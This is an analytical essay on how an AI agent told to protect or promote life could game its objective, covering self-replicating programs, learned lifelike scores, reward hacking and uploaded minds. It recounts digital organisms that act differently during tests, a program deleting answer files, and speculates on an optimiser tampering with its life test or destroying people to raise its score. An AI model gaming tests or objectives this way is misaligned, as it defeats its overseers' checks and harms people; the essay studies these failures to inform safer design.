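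Scoring an agent over a very long period causes a different problem. Over the five billion years in Mautner's proposal, an agent could freeze samples of every species, clear the planet, spend a million years building something more productive and then restore everything. The gap would lower its score by only 0.02%, so a slightly larger living world afterwards would make up for the loss.

Designers could rule this out by forbidding the agent to use the possibility of later restoration as a reason to destroy or displace a living population. The agent could still rely on archives when preparing for wars, fires and diseases that it didn't cause. But an agent that had a use for the land might let a disease wipe out the population there. The designers would therefore also need to make the agent value habitat protection as though no archive existed. In the plant example, halving the risk would then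 count as a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 7.

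## Self-replicating computer programs

Unlike a genome file, some computer programs can copy themselves. A self-replicator is a program or structure that reliably produces working copies of itself. If the copies sometimes contain errors that later copies inherit, a self-replicator seems to satisfy Trifonov's definition of life as self-reproduction with variations. An agent using that definition could raise its score just by running such programs on a computer.

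### Whether a program can be alive

In the late 1980s Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial life, argued that a program could be alive rather than just a model of something alive. The student essay *The Strong Thesis for Artificial Life has a problem* explains that Langton thought life depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so a program that does everything an organism does is alive too. People in the field call this the strong thesis. Few dispute the weak thesis, which is only that such programs can teach biologists something about organisms.

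Early candidates for living programs date from 1953, when the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory cells with numbers that copied themselves into other cells, at distances set by their values. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of numbers began to reproduce together, and that some could reproduce only beside a host.

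Thomas Ray's Tierra (1990) is a population of machine-code programs that compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first self-replicator by hand and made the copying slightly unreliable so that programs would mutate. He expected to spend years adjusting the system, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first run that didn't crash produced parasites. These programs had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs then evolved ways to capture the parasites' processor time. Tierra's parasites, like viruses, need a host to be copied, so it is doubtful that either reproduces itself.

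Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written ancestor. It gives extra processor time to programs that carry out logical operations on numbers, so those programs copy themselves faster.

The philosopher Margaret Boden objected in 1999 that life requires metabolism and that programs have none. An organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and maintain its body, while a simulated metabolism only represents that process. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* by Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), for example, no matter or energy enters or leaves the programs, and the "metabolic" cost is a rule that gives them fewer chances to interact with others if they take more steps to solve a problem.

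This is a good reason to deny that programs are autopoietic, but a weaker one to deny that they reproduce. A program that copies itself leaves a second program in memory that works as well as the first. Lehman and colleagues similarly regard digital evolution as real evolution, because evolution needs only replication, variation and selection.

Langton's supporters can fairly complain that the NASA definition rules out software without argument by requiring a chemical system. The student essay adds that anyone who shares Cleland's or Machery's doubts about defining life can settle the strong thesis only separately for each scientific field, if at all. A designer can still stipulate that software doesn't count as alive, if that matches what the designer wants to protect.

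### How self-replicators arise in BFF

Ray and the makers of Avida each supplied the first self-replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, investigated whether one would arise from random code. Their main system, BFF, extends a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. It works as follows:

1. The system fills a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. A byte has 256 possible values. Ten of these are instructions, and most of the others do nothing.
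2. It picks two strings at random and joins them end to end.
3. It runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program. Two markers, called heads, point to positions in the program. The instructions can move a head, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a loop. Program and data share the same bytes, so the code can rewrite itself and its partner.
4. When the program ends, or has read 8,192 characters, the system cuts it into two 64-byte strings and returns both to the soup.

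No step rewards copying, but if a string happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two such strings. Each can copy itself over another partner.

Self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since random bytes hardly compress and many copies of one string compress very well. (An optimiser could easily exploit this measure, because copies of a string compress well whether or not the string can copy itself.)

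Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify one another. Takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation. When they ran new soups for only 128 rounds, 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, which suggested that self-replicators present by chance at the start didn't explain the takeovers. But when they planted a working self-replicator in the soup, it took over in only 22% of such short runs, so self-replicators could appear and die out unnoticed.

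In July 2026, two of the same researchers and three new colleagues published a follow-up (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, *BFF*). They had built a detector for individual self-replicators, so they could count how many programs they tested before the first self-replicator appeared. In BFF this took about 2.5 million interactions on average, or 5 million programs, since each interaction can change two programs. They then generated random strings with no interaction.

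| Source of programs | Programs tested per self-replicator found |
|---|---|
| BFF interactions | 5,000,000 (to the first) |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, using the mix of bytes that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random strings, half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

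Uniform random strings do badly because they contain only two or three instructions in 64 bytes. The value 64 helps because it can set the heads 64 positions apart, at matching places in the two strings, so a program can start copying without first lining up the heads. With both changes, random sampling needs about 53 times fewer programs than BFF.

This undermines the claim that interaction is especially good at finding self-replicators. Some of the advantage of interaction seems to come from filling the soup with more useful bytes, and a person can choose a better mix by hand. The comparison does favour the person, who knows which bytes are instructions. When the researchers instead changed 1% of the bytes at a time, with every value equally likely, they needed 440 million programs, far more than BFF needed. But an optimiser would also know which bytes are instructions, so it could use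 the faster method.

Interaction still matters for takeovers. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far the system could combine copied pieces of code, self-replicators still appeared but couldn't take over. Self-replicators probably appear more easily than they take over. In a soup of 131,072 strings, 2.5 million interactions take only about 38 rounds, while most of the 2024 runs had no takeover in 16,000 rounds. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two papers mostly used different versions of the language.

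### The detector as a test for life

The detector tests for the copying part of Trifonov's definition of life. It runs nine trials of a program. In each, it places the program in front of 64 bytes of random noise and runs the pair. It then moves whatever is in the second half to the front, adds fresh noise and runs the pair again, for five runs in all. A self-replicator survives because it writes itself over the noise each time, while other programs disappear after the first run.

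The score is the smaller of two counts, each between 0 and 64. The first is the number of positions in the final front half that match the original program in at least three of the nine trials. The second is the number of positions in the final back half where at least three trials agree. Pure noise almost always scores zero, since the chance of three or more matches with the original at any one position is about 1 in 200,000.

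Knierim and colleagues count a program as a self-replicator if it scores at least 48. They don't require 64 because many working self-replicators leave a few unimportant bytes of their partner in place. They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but the results hardly change for any threshold above about 20.

The detector is designed to ignore programs that copy themselves to the wrong position in the partner string. It also wrongly accepts at least one program that eventually stops replicating. In the paper's example, the copying mechanism occupies four bytes near the front of the string, followed by the values 128 and 130 in alternation. Each copy lands two positions further along. The alternating pattern looks the same after this shift, so the only mismatches are the four positions the mechanism has left and the four it has moved to. The other 56 bytes match, and the program passes easily.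 But after about thirty generations at most, the mechanism reaches the end of the string, wraps round to the front and breaks.

Running the test for fifty generations would catch this program but not one that fails at the sixtieth. Synthetic cells raise the same difficulty, since SpudCells falter after about five divisions. But an agent would gain little from this mistake, because self-replicators that work indefinitely are just as easy to make. The false inclusions that matter most for a life objective are programs that the detector correctly classifies as self-replicators.

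### Programs that behave differently during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, ran into a more serious problem with testing. He wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

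Lehman and colleagues explain that Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Mutants that stopped replicating when they received those inputs escaped deletion, then replicated quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random inputs of the main environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some tasks sped up replication, and organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

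Something similar happened in Cicala and colleagues' experiments, which used 32-byte programs for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. The system first tests whether a program can calculate a polynomial, then may pair it with another program, which it can overwrite with a copy of itself. One of the processor's registers always starts at zero during pairing, but during the test it holds the program's input, which is usually not zero. Some lineages evolved to check this register and skip their copying code during the test, saving 32 to 46 steps. Anyone who looked for replication only during the test would have classified these lineages as unable to replicate.

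Ofria's test penalised fast replication, so evolution favoured organisms that replicated less during the test. An objective to protect or promote life would reward replication, so an optimiser might produce programs that replicate only during the test. Checking how programs behave in normal use, as Ofria eventually did, is a better safeguard than making the test more elaborate.

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes about digital evolution, many of them about specification gaming. When Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed over the ground, they evolved into towers that fell over. In another project, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring software gave it and its rivals perfect scores. An agent that can edit the test it uses to identify life could tamper with that test in a similar way.

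### What a self-replicator costs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran programs in a version of the language Forth on a single long tape. Their computer executed about 3 billion instructions a second, and effective self-replicators usually emerged after about a minute, or 180 billion instructions. They don't report its power use, but if it drew 100 watts, finding a self-replicator took about 6,000 joules.

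Copying a self-replicating program takes much less time and energy. A program that uses four or five instructions to copy each of its 64 bytes needs about 300 instructions in total. At the same speed and power, that takes a ten-millionth of a second and 10 microjoules. An *E. coli* bacterium takes about 20 minutes to divide in rich broth, but the food it needs contains only about 0.01 microjoules, roughly a thousandth of the energy the computer uses.

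| | Time per copy | Energy per copy | Copies per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-byte program | 0.0000001 seconds | 10 microjoules | 100,000 |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 0.01 microjoules | 100,000,000 |

These figures are rough and exclude the energy needed to make the computer and sterilise the broth. They suggest that an agent counting individuals, with energy as its main constraint, would still choose bacterial culture. Ten doublings in the energy efficiency of computing would close the gap in energy per individual. Ordinary file copying would already close much of it, because at 10 gigabytes a second the same computer could duplicate the program about 160 million times a second, using roughly 0.6 microjoules per copy.

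Self-replicating programs take far less energy to make than any organism larger than a microbe. A resting person uses about 100 watts, and over 70 years that power could make 2 × 10¹⁶ programs. If the objective counted every life that began, the agent would prefer the programs to the person unless the objective gave each program less than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the weight it gave a person.

Counting kinds of life instead of individuals would make the problem worse. One of Cicala and colleagues' self-replicators needs only four bytes for its copying code. It copies the other 28 bytes whatever they contain, so its offspring inherit any differences in them. Those 28 bytes allow 256²⁸ versions, or about 3 × 10⁶⁷, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

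The agent could also choose a language that makes copying easier. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring string. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, the shortest self-replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance in billions of executions. An agent could write its own language in which every byte means "copy this string", and all the data in its memory would become self-replicating. The language would supply the copying mechanism, much as a host cell does for a virus.

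A sufficiently elaborate code could make almost any physical process look like a computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) therefore requires that translating between the two be simpler than the computation itself, which would stop an agent from claiming that a rock is running Tierra. The paper also distinguishes self-replication from trivial copying, such as red dye spreading through water. At a minimum, it requires a bounded pattern that changes over time and produces any number of copies that behave in the same way. This minimum is useful, but simple patterns can meet it, including small loops that Langton designed to copy themselves across a grid.

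### Three possible repairs

The simplest fix is to count only chemical systems as life, as the NASA definition does. This excludes every program in Tierra, Avida and BFF, whatever computing costs. The designer would need to specify that the copying must be chemical, or an agent could write BFF programs into DNA and have a machine copy them. The restriction to chemistry would also exclude any living thing with a different physical basis, which might include some programs if Langton was right. The most worrying case is a digital mind, which the objective would let an agent delete to make room for bacteria.

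A designer could instead require open-ended evolution, meaning that a population keeps producing new kinds of adaptation. Many simple systems fail this test. Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli's numbers formed reproducing groups when the same rules applied everywhere, but didn't evolve in an open-ended way. Many animals also fail. The last two northern white rhinos aren't an evolving population, so an agent using this test would have no reason to protect them. It would have more reason to protect influenza, which evolves quickly. No test of finite length can show that evolution will continue indefinitely. The requirement also wouldn't exclude a program that did keep evolving.

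The third option is to give simulations a lower weight than other living things. A Tierra program doesn't simulate any particular organism, so a rule for discounting simulations might miss it unless the rule covered all software. A low weight would also stop protecting other life once programs took few enough resources to run, as in the earlier budget example. A weight of zero avoids this but excludes digital minds, as the chemistry requirement does. Any positive weight low enough to protect people from competition with 64-byte programs would give a digital mind almost no protection.

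The least bad choice is probably to give software no weight in the life objective and to protect digital minds under a separate rule. That rule would depend on whether a program can think or feel, and a program's ability to copy itself doesn't show that it can do either.

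## A search told to find lifelike simulations

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that searches computer simulations for ones that a learned model rates as lifelike or interesting. ASAL is close to an optimiser whose test for life is learned from examples.

### How ASAL works

ASAL starts with a family of simulations, such as Particle Life, in which coloured particles attract and repel each other, or Lenia, in which smooth patterns spread and move across a grid. A list of numbers, θ, sets each simulation's rules, its starting state or both. A renderer turns the simulation's state into a picture.

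The judge is CLIP, a model trained on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), and a picture's vector tends to point in a similar direction to the vector of a phrase that describes it. Write R_T(θ) for the picture after T steps, p_T for the phrase that the researcher wants it to match, and v and u for CLIP's vectors for pictures and phrases. ASAL looks for

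θ* = arg max_θ average_T [ v(R_T(θ)) · u(p_T) ].

The search looks for the simulation whose pictures best match the prompts, averaged over the moments that have a prompt. With a single prompt, it runs 10,000 rounds of 16 simulations each, 160,000 in total, and moves towards the ones that score well.

### Cells and caterpillars

The result most relevant to an AI meant to protect or promote life came from neural cellular automata, grids in which a small neural network updates each square from its neighbours. Kumar and colleagues gave ASAL the prompt "one cell" for an early moment in the simulation and "two cells" for a later one. ASAL found a rule that makes a cell divide on screen, and they write that this rule "inherently enables self-replication".

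That claim is too strong if self-replication means what it meant for computer programs. The prompts stopped at two cells, so the score didn't reward further division. It also didn't require the second cell to come from the first. A blob that faded while two others appeared would have matched the prompts just as well. The score didn't measure inherited differences, which Trifonov's and NASA's definitions both require, or whether a cell makes its own parts, which autopoiesis requires.

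In Particle Life, ASAL could find "a caterpillar" only when the simulation had at least 1,000 particles. Kumar and colleagues take this as an example of new behaviour appearing when a system has more parts. The minimum may also reflect how many dots are needed to draw a recognisable caterpillar. A real caterpillar eats leaves and turns into a moth or butterfly, but CLIP's score would be the same for a simulated one that did neither.

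### Novelty and self-replication

ASAL can also search without a prompt. It then compares each picture in a run with the most similar earlier picture, and selects simulations that keep producing pictures unlike any earlier ones.

Kumar and colleagues applied this novelty score to every rule in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life. In these simulations each square of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two possible present states and nine possible neighbour counts, a rule consists of 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rules. The Game of Life, long a favourite of artificial life researchers, ranked in the top 5%. This is mildly reassuring about the score, although the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

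In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested the same 262,144 rules for self-replication. In 20,152 of them (7.69%), some pattern kept increasing in number. This result had effectively zero correlation with ASAL's novelty score (−0.002). One likely reason is that copies look alike, so a rule that fills the screen with them produces little that looks new.

The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because Yin's labels depend on how long the simulations run. When Yin reran a sample for twice as long, the test reclassified 66% of the non-replicating rules as replicating. Labels this unreliable can hide a real correlation, but they didn't hide every one. In a sample of 600 rules, the number of squares that were on changed by an average of 21% of the grid per step under replicating rules and 34% under the others. This simple measurement of the simulation's activity therefore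 correlated more strongly with replication than CLIP's assessment of the pictures did.

Yin also used a stricter test for what causes the copying. Yin placed a pattern alone on an empty grid, checked that it still replicated, then deleted one square at a time and reran the simulation. A pattern passed if at least half of the deletions stopped it from replicating, since this suggests that its structure does the copying. Yin estimates that 1.56% of all rules have such a pattern. But the test excludes any pattern that survives most deletions, and resistance to damage is not good evidence that something isn't alive. Including those robust patterns would raise the estimate to about 6%.

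### Pizza and microbes

Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, extended ASAL into a system called ASAL++. A second model, Gemma-3, receives a video of the latest Lenia simulation and proposes the next prompt, and ASAL then searches for a simulation to match it. The researchers ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts. In one version the search tried to match only the newest prompt, and in the other, all the prompts so far. They scored the simulations' novelty as 1 minus the similarity between a picture and the closest earlier picture in the same run.

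| Starting prompt | Novelty, newest prompt only | Novelty, all prompts so far |
|---|---|---|
| A pepperoni pizza | 0.058 | 0.057 |
| A slime mould | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| A fungus | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| A microbe | 0.044 | 0.051 |

Runs that began with a pizza scored at least as high as runs that began with any of these organisms, and in the first version the microbe had the lowest score of all nine prompts. Baid and colleagues meant the score to measure visual novelty, not life, so these results don't show a fault in it. But the score would be a poor basis for a life objective. A healthy microbe looks much the same from one minute to the next, so an agent that maximised novelty would have little reason to keep it alive.

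In the pizza runs, Gemma-3 effectively ignored the prompt and proposed "pulsating bioluminescence" instead. Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data linked pictures of Lenia with biology. If so, a second model of this kind is a poor check on the first, since it may also describe a simulation in biological terms because of how the simulation looks.

In some runs the patterns vanished permanently. ASAL++ treats this only as a poor match for the prompt, whereas an objective that protected life would have to treat the loss of every organism as the worst possible outcome.

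Both research groups suggest replacing CLIP with a model that takes video, which would let the score depend on movement and the order of events. The score could then distinguish a cell that splits from two cells that appear out of nowhere, but it still couldn't distinguish either event from a good animation of it.

### When the search can draw anything

ASAL can't produce cartoons because its simulations limit what it can draw. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most flexible family of simulations would let the search set every pixel of a video, which would be "useless for studying emergence". They also report that when a search for a prompt failed, it was often because the simulation couldn't produce the right picture. ASAL's results look sensible partly because its search has so little freedom. An agent acting in the world would have far more freedom, since it could paint, print and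 sculpt.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single image, with no limits on what it could look like, that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings. CLIP gave the real paintings scores between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. An image found by adjusting pixels directly scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten titles, though to a person it looked nothing like any of the paintings. A second search, using a method closely related to ASAL's, reached scores of 0.32 to 0.38.

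Real pictures rarely get a CLIP score much above 0.3, even when the caption fits, so pictures that nobody would take or paint could score much higher. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) had already reported a similar problem in image classifiers, which labelled unrecognisable images produced by artificial evolution with high confidence.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIP in ASAL with DINOv2, which handles only images, and with a plain comparison of pixels. They did this only when searching for a varied collection of simulations, and they judged the collections by eye. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2, and both were clearly better than pixels. This is evidence that learned models capture some of what people mean by variety, but it is little help in judging whether either model would withstand a search for its mistakes.

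### The smiling faces

The worry is older than these models. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building more intelligent machines that value human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether a powerful AI built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces if its learned concept of happiness included them.

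In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to truth. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no human would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them people want. Suppose the training examples include smiles, frowns, cats and boats. A concept that includes molecular smileys and a concept that excludes them agree on every example, so the examples can't show which is right. The number of possible concepts is enormous, because each way of sorting the 2^65,536 possible 256-by-256-pixel black-and-white images into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept.

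He adds that an AI can't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage is killing. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that now divide people never influenced the labels. Similarly, an AI can't learn from photographs of horses and rocks whether people would want it to protect a synthetic cell.

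Hibbard was right that recognition would improve, and a current model can easily explain that a smiley isn't a person. But Freiberger and colleagues' best image wasn't even a crude copy of a painting, so the equivalent for smiles might not look like a smile at all.

Even a perfect recogniser would not have fixed Hibbard's original proposal. Yudkowsky notes that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could still force people's faces into permanent smiles. Similarly, an AI with a perfect concept of life could still meet its objective by filling tanks with bacteria, since every bacterium is alive.

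### How much searching a learned score can bear

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) helps show when learned scores fail. It compares two ways of picking the best of many candidate answers. With an exact check that executes the answers, true quality kept rising with the number of candidates and reached 0.83. With a learned checker, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even though the checker's scores kept rising.

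*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example of how a score can pass ordinary tests and then fail like this. A system produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The score ranks the ordinary outputs correctly but gives the bad one the highest mark. Because the bad output is so rare, the score correlates with true quality on typical output, but strong optimisation for the score selects the bad output almost every time.

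More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a score learned from M comparisons in which someone says which of two items is better. They prove that, in their model, the average improvement in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the items, and p is the share of items relevant to the task. K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. For a system that picks the best of N random candidates, K is about log N − 1 when N is large. Once K exceeds the second term, further searching can't raise the limit.

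With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the size of the largest dataset in the paper's experiments, the second term is 13.3. The improvement therefore can't exceed about 5.2σ, and choosing from more than about 1.6 million candidates can't raise that limit. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 6σ. An agent choosing among a trillion designs for organisms would need at least 180 billion comparisons before the last part of its search could be of any use.

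These figures come from a simplified model. It assumes that the quality of each item is independent of the others, so judging one oak gives no information about the next. This assumption is too pessimistic. The model also treats items that nobody has compared as average, although a search may find disastrous ones. Still, the predicted slow growth with data closely fitted the experiments, in which Aouad and colleagues used a large AI model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on its preferences.

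Image generators provide examples of these failures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against several learned scorers. Every scorer they used for training rewarded distorted pictures, with duplicated limbs or, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two scorers helped only partly, because neither reliably penalised impossible anatomy.

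### Making a learned concept more robust

The advantage of a written definition over a learned concept is that people can read it and predict where it will fail. Critics could see without building anything that some thermodynamic definitions include crystals, whereas Freiberger and colleagues had to run a search to find CLIP's mistakes. A learned concept is attractive because it can weigh many features at once, so a plastic fern with a perfect shape can still fail on texture, growth and smell. But to be more robust than a definition in practice, it would need several things that ASAL's score lacks.

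It would need evidence about processes as well as appearances. For a supposed organism, this could include what it takes in and gives off, whether it repairs damage and what it descended from. Yin's deletion test shows how an experimenter might gather such evidence in a simulation. People would have to take the measurements for the agent.

The model would also need labels for the things an optimiser makes. Designers could run a search, have people label the highest-scoring results, and retrain the model before searching again. Hong and colleagues did something similar by building an extra scorer from about 200 labelled images. Shown a distorted and an undistorted picture, it preferred the undistorted one 80% of the time, compared with 39% to 68% for existing scorers. An error rate of one in five still leaves an optimiser many mistakes to exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*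 (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time.

The third requirement is a limit on the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that pursuing any fixed objective of this kind tends to end in catastrophe once an AI is capable enough, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount can produce good outcomes. This argument applies to written definitions too. With a learned concept, designers could at least base the limit on the amount of labelled data and give no credit for things unlike any labelled example, as a conservative concept would.

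Designers could also require a thing to pass both a learned test and a written one. Hong and colleagues got disappointing results from combining two scorers because both had the same weakness, but a picture model and a requirement for living chemistry have quite different weaknesses. The chemical requirement would exclude everything ASAL has found, and the picture model would probably exclude crystals.

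## Uploaded and other digital minds

An upload would be a software emulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think, remember and decide as that brain did. Nobody has made one yet, not even of an insect. If someone uploaded a human, many people would want to protect the upload, whether or not it could copy itself, because it might be a person.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example of a simulation, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory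 or report that it had none.

### Life without mind, and mind without life

An upload fails all three of the main definitions of life. It doesn't make the chips it runs on, it isn't chemical, and it relies on an operator to copy its files. By Trifonov's definition, a 64-byte program that copies itself is closer to being alive than an uploaded person. An AI that learned the concept of life from examples might or might not count an upload as alive, because an upload could talk like a person but would have no body.

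An upload might have thoughts without being alive, whereas a bacterium is alive by all these tests and almost certainly has no thoughts. Every person so far has had both life and a mind, so a designer who writes "protect life" may never have had to ask which mattered.

### How far brain emulation has come

Work on emulation usually starts with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the slices, and people correct its mistakes. For decades the only complete connectome was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the points where neurons pass signals to each other.

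A connectome doesn't show how strong each signal is or how learning changes it. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the fly's connectome by filling these gaps with simple assumptions. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) notes that only the wiring and the number of contacts came from the map. Another model predicted the type of each synapse, and the researchers gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. Yet when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the proboscis, as in a real fly. Experiments on live flies confirmed most of the model's predictions.

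In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly" and released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the simulation worked. Eon connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Events such as touching sugar activated the model's sensory neurons, the model ran for 15 milliseconds, and software turned the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers trained in advance then moved the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

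Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington trained a simulation of the worm's connectome to make the fly's body walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, concedes that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy".

A later experiment gives better evidence that the wiring matters. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a model of 172,433 neurons from a map that joins the brain to the nerve cord. They kept Shiu's settings and did not train the model. In a simulated body, it reached 95% of the odour sources placed behind walls. It reached 18% when they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

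The model still fell well short of a fly. A fixed rule turned the activity of its leg neurons into forward steps. Before putting it in a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew, and only seven met the team's preset criteria. One failed because the map doesn't show an electrical connection. An odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapses to 15%.

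*FlyHack* (2026) is more sceptical about a different model, which takes its wiring from the fly's visual system and learns its other settings by training. The paper's behavioural tests didn't isolate any effect of the wiring. The two results are compatible because training can make up for the wrong wiring, as it did for Brunton's worm.

To show that they had uploaded a particular fly, researchers would need to find something in the model that this fly had learned. Existing maps are poorly suited to that because flies learn about smells partly by weakening synapses, and a map of contacts doesn't directly show how strong the synapses are.

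Mammals are much further off. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes recording about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse and then mapping a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. Nature Asia's *神経科学:マウスの脳地図が構造と機能の関係性を明らかにする* (2025) reports that the map contains about 84,000 neurons and 524 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, more than 800 times as many. Eon plans to emulate one within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed human brain map also covers about a cubic millimetre, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

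Some newer projects aim to build "digital twins", which predict a brain's behaviour without necessarily reproducing its causes. The start-up Exin let the AI model Claude Opus 5 choose sights and sounds for a live mouse over three nights and build a model that predicted the mouse's responses. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* notes that the data come from one animal and haven't passed peer review. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect five years of data for a model of the human brain, and reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A twin that only predicts is a simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction, however accurate it is.

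### If uploads don't count

An agent whose objective gives uploads no weight could use them as disposable tools, because deleting one would not lower its score. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. For many office tasks, Emma works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. The company also makes copies of her that exist just long enough to solve part of a problem. An agent trying to increase the number of living things might run a million such copies to design a better tank, then delete them without counting the deletions as deaths.

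Excluding uploads would also affect people who want to be uploaded. Mapping a brain in the detail uploading requires destroys it, so the agent would count every upload as a death and try to prevent it, even if the person was already dying. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, and found them divided on whether emulation could count as revival. An agent that gave uploads no weight would act as though emulation could not count.

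### If uploads count

If an upload instead counts as much as a living person, the agent has a reason to replace people with uploads as soon as uploads need fewer resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much mental life for the same energy. By the budget argument, an agent with constant returns would spend everything on uploads unless each counted for less than 1/120 of a person. It would scan people's brains, destroying them in the process, and count the result as a rise in population.

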